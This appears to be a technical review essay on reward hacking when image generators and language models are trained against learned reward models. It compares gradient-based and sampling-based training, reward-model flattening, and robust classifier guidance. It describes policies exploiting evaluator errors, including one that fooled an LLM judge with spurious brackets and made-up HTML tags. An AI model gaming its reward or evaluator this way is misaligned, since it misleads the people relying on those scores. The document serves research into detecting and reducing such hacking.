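Few studies directly examine what reward models respond to. *HARVE* (2026) estimates "hacking directions" separately inside each of eight language reward models, using answers that fooled that model. It therefore locates errors but does not test whether the models share them.

Adapting Ilyas and colleagues' experiment to reward models could show more about whether the exploited features predict human preference, though nobody seems to have tried it. Researchers could take pairs of pictures, slightly alter each losing picture until a reward model scored it above the winner, and relabel the altered picture as the winner. If a new reward model trained on these pairs predicted people's real choices better than chance, the alterations would have to contain features that predict preference.

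### Do other evaluators share the errors?

A simpler test is to train a generator on one reward model and score its pictures with other models trained on similar ratings. Those models' scores should also rise if training exploits a real regularity, but not if it exploits a bug in the first model.

People also have to rate the pictures, because a real improvement would raise every evaluator's score. If the other evaluators' scores rose while people's ratings fell, that would be evidence that a shared regularity had been pushed too far. Even then, the evaluators might share a bug. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, calls it unlikely that separately trained networks would have the same accidental quirks, but a commenter notes that different programmers often write the same bug.

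For image evaluators, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) and its extension, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), trained models that fill in missing parts of pictures on preference data built with different reward models. With FLUX.1 Fill as the base model, training on data from the reward model HPSv2 ranked first or second in 9 of 12 evaluations by public reward models, and GPT-4's evaluations broadly matched these results. With BrushNet as the base model, HPSv2 data ranked first or second in only 4 of 12, and GPT-4's evaluations largely favoured data from the reward model PickScore. The researchers suspect that HPSv2 shares biases with many other reward models.

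The BrushNet result is weak support for that, but combining reward models worked well. The combination came first or second in 11 of 12 evaluations with BrushNet and 7 of 12 with FLUX.1 Fill, and in 3 of GPT-4's 4 evaluations with each. The researchers suppose that it worked by weakening the individual models' biases. If so, the models cannot share all of those biases. Neither paper followed a reward model's gradient. Eyring and colleagues did, but the aesthetic score that fell when they maximized ImageReward measures something else. Kim and Sim's cross-evaluator scores for flattened reward models are closer to the test needed here.

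There is more evidence from language models, where training uses sampled scores. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, searched for bugs much as Nakkiran had. They trained a policy to maximize

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), with λ usually above 1

for a prompt x and a response y, as long as the score R₁ of the target reward model stayed above a threshold. In one experiment, the two reward models differed only in the random order of their training data, and a third, "gold" reward model played the part of human judgment. A strict success was a response that R₁ scored above average and the gold model scored more than 1.96 standard deviations below it. On test prompts, the policy achieved this every time. Real reward models also gave high scores to responses without punctuation or with random text in the middle.

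So reward models have many individual errors, but the search was designed to find them. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy on R₁ alone, for three times the optimal length, only 1.3% of its attacks met the strict standard. Ordinary overoptimization in this experiment therefore rarely produced responses that scored high on one reward model and very low on the gold model. Individual errors may still matter over longer runs, since retraining the reward models on the adversarial responses allowed about three times as many training steps before reward hacking appeared.

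Combining several reward models is another indirect test. If each exploited error were peculiar to one network, averaging enough networks would remove most of the incentive to exploit it. Bukharin and colleagues summarize earlier work in which such ensembles slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it, so some errors are probably shared. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that text tuned to score well with one language-model judge also got the highest scores from other judges. But *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Evaluators may therefore agree less as a policy moves further from the rated outputs.

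### The same ascent on a robust classifier

We can separate the effect of the evaluator's features from the effect of gradient ascent by changing the features and keeping the ascent the same. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* by adversarially training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs. They started from a random image with the typical colours and layout of a class, then followed the classifier's input gradient for 60 steps to make that class more likely. This produced varied, recognizable pictures of the class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* explains that the same procedure makes imperceptible, meaningless changes when used with an ordinary classifier.

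The robust classifier was trained against image changes with a vector length of 3, but gradient ascent could move an image by up to 40. The classifier's gradient remained meaningful far outside its training range. No pretrained generator filtered the gradient, though the starting images supplied some realistic structure.

The Gaussian example suggests why. For adversarial training, Ilyas and colleagues derive a learned covariance of

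Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²)

where λ falls as the attacks get stronger. If λ is 4, the learned variances of colour and the fine pattern rise from 1 and 0.01 to 1.46 and 0.31. The gradient changes from (1, 10) to (0.69, 0.33), and colour now provides 81% of the gain in score instead of 1%. Gradient ascent therefore does not inevitably produce static. What it produces depends heavily on which features the evaluator uses.

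However, robust features did not stop the ascent from exploiting the evaluator. The generated ImageNet pictures got an Inception score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer to the classifier behind the Inception score and make it very confident. This second evaluator therefore overrated the pictures, even though they were recognizable.

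In another experiment, they trained a robust classifier to distinguish horses from zebras and used it to turn photographs of zebras into horses. One version failed, apparently because the classifier associated horses with blue sky. Blue sky may well have predicted horses in the training photographs, and adversarial training against small changes does little to stop a classifier from relying on something so visible.

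Ratings are also harder to maximize safely than class labels. A zebra with extra stripes is usually still recognizable as a zebra, but adding colour to a picture eventually makes it worse. A reward model trained to resist small changes might therefore steer a generator away from static but still reward it for garish colours.

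## Does flattening the reward model reduce the hacking?

If pathwise training hacks a reward model by following adversarial directions, removing those directions should reduce the hacking. Along an adversarial direction, a tiny change to the picture changes the score a lot, so a reward model with many such directions has a steep, uneven score. Several groups have tried to flatten the score or keep the policy away from its steep parts. Their results improved, but it is harder to tell whether the adversarial directions had caused the hacking.

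### Sharpness and preference during training

Kim and Sim expect a reward model to agree with people where its score is flat and to disagree with them where it is sharp. They define sharpness as the largest drop in score within a small distance ρ of a picture, averaged over pictures. Finding the largest drop exactly is expensive, so they take one step of length ρ against the input gradient u:

sharpness ≈ average of [ r(x) − r(x − ρu/|u|) ]

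For a small ρ, this is approximately ρ|u|, so sharpness essentially measures the length of the input gradient, regardless of whether the gradient points toward a better picture or an error.

They then trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT on the reward model HPSv2 and tracked the sharpness of HPSv2 throughout. Because they could not have people rate every image, they used scores from two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, instead. Sharpness correlated with PickScore at −0.802 and with ImageReward at −0.669.

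These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because sharpness and PickScore may both drift as training goes on. If sharpness rose by a fixed amount at every checkpoint and PickScore fell by a fixed amount, their correlation would be −1 whatever the cause, and the number of training steps would predict PickScore just as well. A better test would compare pictures from the same checkpoint to see whether HPSv2 overrates the ones where its score is sharpest. Kim and Sim also report choosing the one-step measure over multi-step versions because it correlated best, which probably inflates the correlations somewhat.

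Drift is a serious alternative explanation for the hacking. Zhai and colleagues attribute reward hacking in noise optimization to the distance between the new pictures and the original generator's. As pictures move away from those that people rated, the reward model may make more errors and also have larger gradients, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' networks did on test images. In that case, the larger gradients would accompany the errors without causing them.

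### Training on a flattened score

A correlation can't settle this, but an intervention might. Kim and Sim replace the score of a picture with the lowest score nearby:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + δ), over all δ with |δ| < ρ

Kim and Sim were inspired by randomized smoothing, which makes a trained classifier more robust without retraining it. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the smoothed classifier returns the label that the original gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. If that label is common enough, no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the result. Kim and Sim's method has no such guarantee, but it takes little computation. At each training step, they move the generated picture by ρ against the input gradient, compute a new input gradient there, and backpropagate that one through the generator,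 leaving the reward model unchanged.

Suppose a score has a broad hill of height 1 that falls to zero over a distance of 1, and a spike of height 2 that falls to zero over a distance of 0.005. Ordinary ascent may end on the spike. The lowest score within ρ = 0.01 of the spike's tip is 0, while the lowest within the same distance of the hilltop is 0.99, so the flattened score is higher at the hilltop.

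But flattening makes no difference to an error that is the same everywhere. In the earlier example, the true objective was x − y² and the learned score was x + 5y. With a ρ of 0.1, the flattened score is x + 5y − 0.51, which has the same gradient as before, so the policy goes wrong just as quickly. More generally, for a small ρ, the method approximately maximizes

r(x) − ρ|u|

This penalizes a steep score only where the policy can reach a less steep one, so a steady bias toward saturated colours would survive.

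Kim and Sim also flatten the score with respect to the generator's weights. They move the weights a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the score fastest, compute the gradient there, and apply it to the original weights. This step changes the picture by about −ρ_w J Jᵀu/|Jᵀu|. The method therefore tests how much the score drops along directions the generator can easily produce, whereas the first method also covers directions the generator may never use.

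They tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for ρ and ρ_w, and 0.01 worked best for both. If the code follows the published formula with colour values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.01 spread over the image's 786,432 values averages about 0.00001 per value, roughly 350 times smaller than the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Flattening at that scale would remove only extremely fine spikes in the reward.

### The generators' scores improved, including the one they trained on

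The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's test prompts, first without flattening and then with both kinds. DRTune, the only new method here, computes gradients at a tenth of the denoising steps, evenly spaced. Like ReFL, it jumps to a predicted final picture.

| Training method | HPSv2 (used for training) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
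| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 → 32.02 | 20.35 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

(These figures for the trained generators come from the paper's ablation table. Its main table differs in a few places and gives 1.452 instead of 0.903 for DRTune, but the paper's text also has 0.903.)

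Most of the unmodified methods show little reward hacking to reduce, though Kim and Sim present these results as a reduction in it. Unmodified ReFL and DRTune both raised all three scores by a wide margin, and only AlignProp lowered PickScore on these prompts. Across all its generators and prompt sets, the paper has 18 comparisons with a single training reward. Unmodified training lowered PickScore slightly in seven of them and never lowered ImageReward.

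Flattening raised all three scores in all 18 comparisons, and it brought PickScore back above the original generator's level in those seven. The clearest cases are on Stable Diffusion 3, where unmodified DRTune lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33 and the flattened version reached 22.41. The adversarial explanation predicts this pattern, though the tables don't show how much the scores vary between repeated runs.

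Flattening also raised the HPSv2 score, which is odd, because removing sharp errors should lower the score of a generator that had been getting part of its score from them. Sharp errors may trap the generator at a mediocre score. Or the gradient may be less erratic after flattening, so training makes more progress on everything, including real quality.

AlignProp's results suggest the second possibility. Without flattening, it gained only about 1.5 points of HPSv2, while ReFL gained 11.4, so it was hardly optimizing its reward. With flattening, it reached 32.02. On a straight line from the original generator to unmodified ReFL, that HPSv2 score corresponds to a PickScore of about 21.60 and an ImageReward of about 0.57. AlignProp with flattening scored 21.53 and 0.528, so it was about as good as unmodified ReFL would be at the same HPSv2 score.

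A fairer measure of hacking is how much the other scores improve for each extra point of HPSv2. Unmodified ReFL gained 0.12 points of PickScore per point of HPSv2, and flattening added further gains at a rate of 0.20. For DRTune, the rate fell from 0.12 to 0.02. The advantage of flattening is therefore much less consistent when we account for the training score.

The two kinds of flattening also had mixed results when used separately. Image flattening tests the adversarial explanation more directly, because it moves the picture along the input gradient. Alone, it raised AlignProp's HPSv2 score from 25.12 to 30.98, but weight flattening alone raised it to 31.56. With DRTune, either kind alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, although Kim and Sim write that each consistently improves every score.

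The results give some evidence that reduced drift isn't the whole explanation. Kim and Sim used FID to measure how far the trained generators' pictures had moved from the original generator's. Flattening reduced this distance from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but increased it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. DRTune's scores rose anyway, so staying closer to the original can't explain that improvement.

None of this shows what people would prefer. PickScore and ImageReward can reveal errors specific to HPSv2, but not errors that all three share. Hong and colleagues found that quite different reward models favour pictures with the same kinds of artifacts. Kim and Sim also ran a study with 17 human raters, which they describe as supporting evidence but too small for firm conclusions.

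A useful control would move the picture the same distance in a random direction instead of against the gradient. If that helped as much, the benefit would have little to do with adversarial directions. Human raters could then compare pictures with equal HPSv2 scores, so that better optimization would not count as less hacking.

### Guidance by a robust classifier

Human judgments provide better evidence for changing the evaluator itself. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad trained a classifier to resist adversarial attacks and used its gradient to guide a frozen diffusion model. Kim and Sim consider this kind of training impractical for a reward model because it needs a more expressive network and more labelled data.

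A classifier used for guidance has to work on noisy pictures because it is used at every denoising step. Kawar, Ganz and Elad therefore added noise to each training picture and then attacked it with up to seven gradient steps, limiting the change to a length of 0.5. They stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, because heavy noise and a full attack together could have been too hard for the classifier early in training.

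Their argument for robust training rests partly on Srinivas and Fleuret's proof about classifier gradients. Adding the same function of the picture, g(x), to every class's score changes the gradient of each score by ∇g but leaves the predicted probabilities the same. However, guidance uses the gradient of the log-probability, which doesn't change because g cancels out. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary guidance gradients are arbitrary. The x + 5y example gives a stronger reason for doubt, because the training data never vary in y and so don't determine the gradient in that direction.

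The comparison of the two classifiers used ImageNet pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. Precision is the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that resemble generated ones.

| | No guidance | Ordinary classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

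The robust classifier's lower recall seems to come from stronger guidance rather than from robustness. The comparison used each classifier's best guidance strength, which was twice as high for the robust one. When both used the higher strength, the robust classifier had better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53).

The human survey matters more than FID, because FID depends on a classifier that guidance may be attacking. Raters gave 5,018 answers comparing 200 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair made from the same class and starting noise. They preferred the robust classifier's picture in 40.4% of answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%, and had no preference in the rest. By majority vote, the robust classifier won 61.5% of pairs and lost 31.5%. Where it lost, the ordinary classifier's pictures mostly had better lighting, saturation or focus.

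So removing adversarial directions from an evaluator can make pictures look better to people. But the ordinary classifier achieved about 96% of the robust one's improvement in FID, so its gradient can't have had a mostly adversarial effect, unless the FID scores were misleading. The diffusion model's frozen weights may have limited the damage. A generator whose weights are trained for thousands of steps could benefit more from a robust evaluator, but this experiment didn't test that.

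### Sharpness matters without the input gradient

Language models provide a different test, because their training usually doesn't use the evaluator's input gradient. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small language models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The judge, a second language model, saw the correct solution and rated each answer's correctness from 1 to 5.

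Without any safeguard, the judge's ratings rose sharply while the policy's real accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The policy had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags. As the hacking began, the length of a gradient increased.

This is the gradient of the average reward J with respect to the policy's weights, estimated from sampled answers by a variant of GRPO. Nobody differentiated the judge. In pathwise training with a single output, the corresponding gradient is Jᵀu (where J is the matrix of derivatives from before), so its length depends on both the evaluator and the policy. Ackermann and colleagues penalize its square and maximize

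average reward − γ |gradient of the average reward|²

To do this, they compute the gradient, move the weights slightly along it, and compute it again. The difference between the two gradients shows how the gradient's length is changing. Kim and Sim's weight flattening is closely related because, to a first approximation, it penalizes the gradient's length instead of its square.

The following table gives accuracy on the test problems. A rule-based check compares the final answer with the correct one, so it is much harder to fool than a judge.

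| Reward | Policy's parameters | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The rule-based rows provide a control, which Kim and Sim's experiments lack. In those rows, the gradient penalty improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points, which suggests that it helps training in general. With the judge, it improved accuracy by 20 and 66 points, so most of that benefit must come from preventing the policy from exploiting the judge.

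The timing of the increase in gradient length is less informative. A small step along the gradient raises the average reward in proportion to the gradient's squared length, so the gradient is long almost by definition when a policy discovers a trick that quickly raises the judge's rating. It would also be long if the policy had discovered a much better way to solve the problems.

Drift is less of a problem in a run on summarizing Reddit posts. Ackermann and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained the policy with a smaller one. They measured how well the smaller model predicted the large model's preferences between the policy's current summaries. They also applied a KL penalty and periodically reset its reference to the current policy. After each reset, the gradient's length jumped and then fell, and the smaller model's loss fell along with it. Two quantities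 that merely drifted in opposite directions would not rise and fall together like this, though both might depend on how fast the policy was changing. In a separate experiment, stronger gradient penalties led to a lower loss, which is more direct evidence that steepness and error are connected.

Ackermann and colleagues also prove a link between the two. Suppose the true reward differs by at most Lδ between any two outputs within a distance δ of each other, while the reward model's scores for some such pairs differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. If a fraction P of the policy's pairs are of this kind, the reward model's comparison loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

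2 (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² P

For example, if Lδ is 0.1, K is 2 and P is 10%, the excess is at least 0.025. The reasoning is that if two outputs are nearly the same and people value them about equally, a large difference in score must be a mistake. The proof connects this to the policy's weights by assuming continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, which doesn't describe text. The main assumption, that people value similar outputs about equally, is doubtful even for maths answers, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

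These results support the idea that reward models tend to be wrong where their scores are steep, but they weaken the case that the input gradient leads policies there. A policy trained on sampled ratings found the judge's errors without that gradient, and a penalty on steepness still helped. So if flattening also helps image generators, that doesn't show that sampling-based training would have avoided the same errors. The brackets and tags were also unlike the tiny changes in an adversarial image, because anyone reading the answers would have noticed them.

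### Errors on flat ground

Ackermann and colleagues warn that their penalty could favour regions where the reward is flat but wrong. The penalty might then cause reward hacking, and a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no reward with this property.

Image reward models may well have broad errors. ORM, one of the reward models that Hong and colleagues tested, mostly gave flawed and flawless pictures the same score. Flattening such a score further would not push the generator to remove an extra arm. An evaluator can also have a gradient that looks flat and still be easy to fool by other means. Like the sharpness-aware training that Crawford and colleagues tested on classifiers, flattening is best suited to narrow, isolated errors, which may be a small part of what a generator exploits.

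## Do gradient-trained policies hack faster than sampling-trained ones?

Policies trained on an evaluator's gradient usually raise their proxy score sooner than policies trained on sampled scores, as expected, since finding a direction in a high-dimensional output by sampling takes many samples. This doesn't show whether they also hack sooner. If gradient training of an image generator speeds up real improvements and harmful changes alike by a factor of ten, a developer who stops before the pictures get worse will have the same pictures in a tenth of the time. But if the harmful changes begin at a lower proxy score, the pictures will be worse even if the developer stops in time. Published comparisons rarely separate these two cases.

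### Faster by which measure?

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 on the reward model ImageReward using several methods, including DRaFT-LV and their own version of DDPO. DRaFT-LV backpropagates through only the last denoising step, while DDPO is a 2023 sampling-based method that applies PPO to the denoising steps. They stress that their method converged in about 1,000 steps and DRaFT in about 4,000, contrary to the common belief that reinforcement learning is slow.

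But the steps differ in size. A DRaFT step used 3 images on each of 128 GPUs, while a step of their own method used 16 images per GPU and updated the weights five times. The two middle rows of this table come from those figures.

| Cost of training until the reward levelled off | DRaFT-LV | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 4,000 | about 1,000 |
| Weight updates | about 4,000 | about 5,000 |
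| Images generated | about 1.5 million | about 2.0 million |
| Hours on 128 GPUs | 8.4 | 12.1 |

The sampling-based method was four times as fast if we count steps, but it took 44% longer by the clock.

All four rows measure how fast the proxy score levels off, not how fast the policy hacks it. To measure hacking, researchers also have to track true quality during training. They can measure the speed of hacking by recording how much computation a run has used when true quality peaks. They can also plot true quality against the proxy score to see whether one method achieves higher true quality at the same score, regardless of speed.

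KL divergence, another common measure, is a poor way to compare image methods. If two versions of a denoising step add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by a vector of length D, the KL divergence between them is D²/(2σ²). Suppose training shifts each of a latent's 16,384 numbers by 0.01. The KL divergence is then 0.8 at an early step with a σ of 1, but 82 at a late step with a σ of 0.1. If the sampler adds no noise, it is infinite. A method that mostly changes late steps, as ReFL does, will therefore have a large KL divergence even if it barely changes the picture.

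### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The most careful measurements of overoptimization come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, to avoid the cost of human ratings. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

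They did this in two ways. Best-of-n generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the language model at all. The other way was PPO. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data, and they differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

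Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. So the gold score declines more gradually under reinforcement learning, relative to where it peaks.

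Per unit of KL divergence, PPO improved the answers and overoptimized much more slowly than best-of-n. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, while a tiny but well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot. Pathwise training is a good candidate for producing such well-aimed changes.

PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score. PPO had the larger gap between the two scores at first, but later reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n.

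Neither method uses the input gradient, so these results don't directly test pathwise training. They do show that overoptimization can happen without the gradient and without training the policy. Best-of-n only picks among the original model's answers, and picking from enough of them still lowered the gold score.

Simple random noise in the ratings can't explain the decline either. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on gold. Selecting for higher proxy scores therefore still raises the gold score on average, but only by half as much. As Gao and colleagues point out, the decline they observed requires a different kind of noise or error.

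They also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the run at a lower KL divergence but did not change the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that the penalty result may depend on their settings.

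Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on how far optimization can help, whatever the method. They model the possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of true reward with standard deviation σ. If the preference data contain M comparisons, K is the KL divergence from the original policy, and every answer is admissible for every prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

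σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

With ImageReward's 136,892 comparisons, the logarithm would be 12.5 and the maximum gain would be 5.0σ. The ceiling stops rising once the KL divergence exceeds 12.5. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the maximum gain by only 9%.

The proof makes no assumption about how the policy was trained, so in this model pathwise training could reach the ceiling sooner but not exceed it. The model is crude, however, because it treats answers as independent. A comparison between two answers therefore gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models generalize from the pictures that people rated to others. An optimizer can also do far worse than the ceiling. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues found that the square-root-of-a-logarithm law fitted well both for best-of-n and for reweighting outputs by their scores, but they too used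 only scores, not gradients.

### The same gradient on average

If the policy is stochastic and the score is smooth, pathwise and sampling-based training have the same expected gradient. The earlier toy example used a linear score, but the result also holds for curved ones.

Take a policy whose output is a single number x = m + noise, where training adjusts m, and let q be the probability density of the noise. The average score is

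∫ r(x) q(x − m) dx

Sampling-based training differentiates the density. Raising m shifts the density to the right, so the derivative is

−∫ r(x) q′(x − m) dx

Integration by parts moves the derivative from the density to the score:

∫ r′(x) q(x − m) dx

This is the input gradient averaged over the policy's outputs, which is what pathwise training estimates. For a network with many weights, the chain rule extends the result to each weight.

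So both methods climb the same hill, and that hill is the score after the policy's noise has blurred it. The blurring matters for adversarial errors. Suppose the true objective is x and the learned score is

r(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x)

The sine term changes the score only slightly, but it makes the slope vary between −9 and 11. If the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the sine term's contribution to the average slope shrinks by a factor of e^(12.5). The average slope is then within 0.0001 of 1, so on average neither method follows the sine term. A policy without noise does follow it, and with small enough steps gets stuck on a peak within about 0.06 of where it started. Getting stuck this way could explain why flattening raised the training score as well as the other scores in Kim and Sim's experiments.

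Pathwise estimates can also be noisier than sampling-based ones, as the ripple example shows. A single pathwise estimate of the slope there has a standard deviation of about 7. A sampling-based estimate that first subtracts the average score (a standard refinement) has a standard deviation of about 2, so it needs about a twelfth as many samples for the same precision. But the example has only one output number, and with thousands of outputs, pathwise estimates are normally far less noisy unless the score is very rough.

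Blurring does nothing about broad errors, such as the 5y term in the earlier score x + 5y.

Noise in the gradient estimates slows training, partly because of how the optimizer scales its steps. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's root mean square. In the toy example from the first section, the sampling-based estimate for weight a had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 6, so its root mean square was 7.2 and Adam's average step is 0.55 times the learning rate. The pathwise estimate had no noise, so its step is the full learning rate. The policy trained on samples therefore moves in nearly the same direction at about half the speed, not counting any speedup from a larger batch.

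If this were the only difference between the two methods, a plot of true quality against proxy score would look the same for both, and pathwise training would just move along the curve faster.

### Where the equality breaks down

Real pathwise methods for image generators violate the theorem's conditions in several ways, and these are where a difference in kind could come from.

The DDIM sampler's only randomness is the starting noise, but sampling-based methods need noise at every denoising step, so they train a different kind of policy. Noise at every step smooths the reward model's score in all directions, including pixel-level static. Starting noise smooths it only in the ways that images from different draws differ, and those images hardly differ in static. A policy trained with DDIM is therefore more exposed to fine variations in the score, though the noise in a sampler's last few steps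 is small and may not smooth much either.

Truncation probably matters more. Suppose a picture's score depends equally on its layout, which early denoising steps settle, and its texture, which late steps settle. Assume for simplicity that each step has its own weights. Training with the full gradient would improve both, but DRaFT-LV uses only the part of the gradient for texture. It would therefore raise the score only by changing texture, including toward any textures the reward model overrates. In a real generator all steps share the same weights, so the layout changes too, but the training doesn't direct those changes toward a higher score. Sampling-based training that uses all the steps doesn't have this bias.

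If the score has jumps, pathwise training can fail completely. Suppose the score is 1 when an object detector's confidence exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so every pathwise estimate is zero. For a policy centred on the threshold with standard normal noise, the true derivative of the expected score is 0.40, which sampling can easily estimate. Pathwise training therefore can't exploit this reward, but other methods may still fool it easily.

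Sampling-based methods also depart from the plain gradient. PPO limits how far each update can change an action's probability, and Zhang and colleagues set this limit very low, at 0.0001. The limit mostly slows training, but it can also change which outputs the policy learns from.

The equality therefore rules out the explanation that the input gradient reveals errors that scores alone could never lead to. Pathwise methods as people run them may still be biased toward late steps and fine detail, which remains a possible explanation.

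### Comparisons on image generators

Clark and colleagues compared their pathwise method, DRaFT, with DDPO, and Prabhudesai and colleagues did the same with AlignProp. Both groups reported better rewards for the pathwise method, which is evidence about how fast these methods raise the proxy score. Clark and colleagues also saw hacking when they trained on an aesthetic score for long enough, as the model collapsed to very similar pictures that all scored high.

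Zhang and colleagues found that ReFL and DRaFT often produced over-detailed pictures with high-frequency noise. They hypothesize that direct access to the reward model's gradient makes these methods more prone to reward hacking. They trained each method on the same 1.5 million prompts until its reward levelled off, then had people compare the pictures for 400 prompts, with five raters per comparison. The scores below are for prompts written by real users, and a rank of 1 is best.

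| Method | Input gradient? | ImageReward (used for training) | Aesthetic score | Rank with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT-LV | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

(Reward-weighted training imitates the original generator's pictures, giving more weight to those with high scores. RAFT repeatedly imitates the best pictures from the current generator.)

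DRaFT-LV and the sampling-based, DDPO-like method ended with almost the same ImageReward score, so we can roughly compare them at equal proxy score. The aesthetic score fell by 0.14 with DRaFT-LV and rose by 0.14 with the DDPO-like method, and people preferred the DDPO-like method's pictures. This is the best evidence in the paper that the two methods differ in kind and not just in speed.

The two methods differed in more than the gradient. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on the original denoising loss with real pictures as well, which DRaFT did not. When they removed this loss, their sampling-based method produced grainy artifacts and less realistic pictures, much as the pathwise methods did. DRaFT also trained only low-rank adapters, used a learning rate 25 times as high, and had a much smaller batch.

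ReFL did include the denoising loss, so the missing safeguard can't explain its high-frequency noise. But ReFL also raised ImageReward far more than any other method. It gained 1.12 points in 6.9 hours, against 0.68 points in 12.1 hours for the sampling-based method, or about three times as much per hour. Since every run continued until the reward levelled off, ReFL reached a much higher proxy score, where one would expect more hacking from any method. It would have been fairer to compare ReFL's pictures from the moment it passed 0.845 with the sampling-based method's final pictures. The paper includes pictures from different stages of ReFL's training, but no human ratings of them.

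The human ranking is also hard to explain if the gradient is the main cause, since the three methods that don't use it came first, second and last. RAFT diverged during training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on images it had generated itself.

Kang and colleagues ran a comparison that controls for the proxy score better. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT, ReFL, DDPO and a new method, and plotted scores from three prompt-aware preference models and two measures of image diversity against the training reward as it rose. When the reward was an aesthetic score, DRaFT and ReFL reached high values, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped sharply. DDPO never reached comparable aesthetic scores, and its diversity also collapsed quickly, so avoiding the reward model's gradient didn't preserve diversity at the scores it did reach.

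This kind of failure happens easily with an aesthetic score because the score doesn't depend on the prompt. A generator can draw the same beautiful landscape every time without lowering its score.

### A pathwise method that hacks less

Kang and colleagues' own method, SQDF, uses the input gradient too. It takes a noisy picture from a store of earlier ones, denoises it by one step with fresh noise, and has a second network (a consistency model, trained to jump straight to a clean picture) predict the finished image. It scores the prediction and backpropagates to the weights through that one denoising step. Training maximizes

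γ^(t−1) · r(predicted picture) − α · KL

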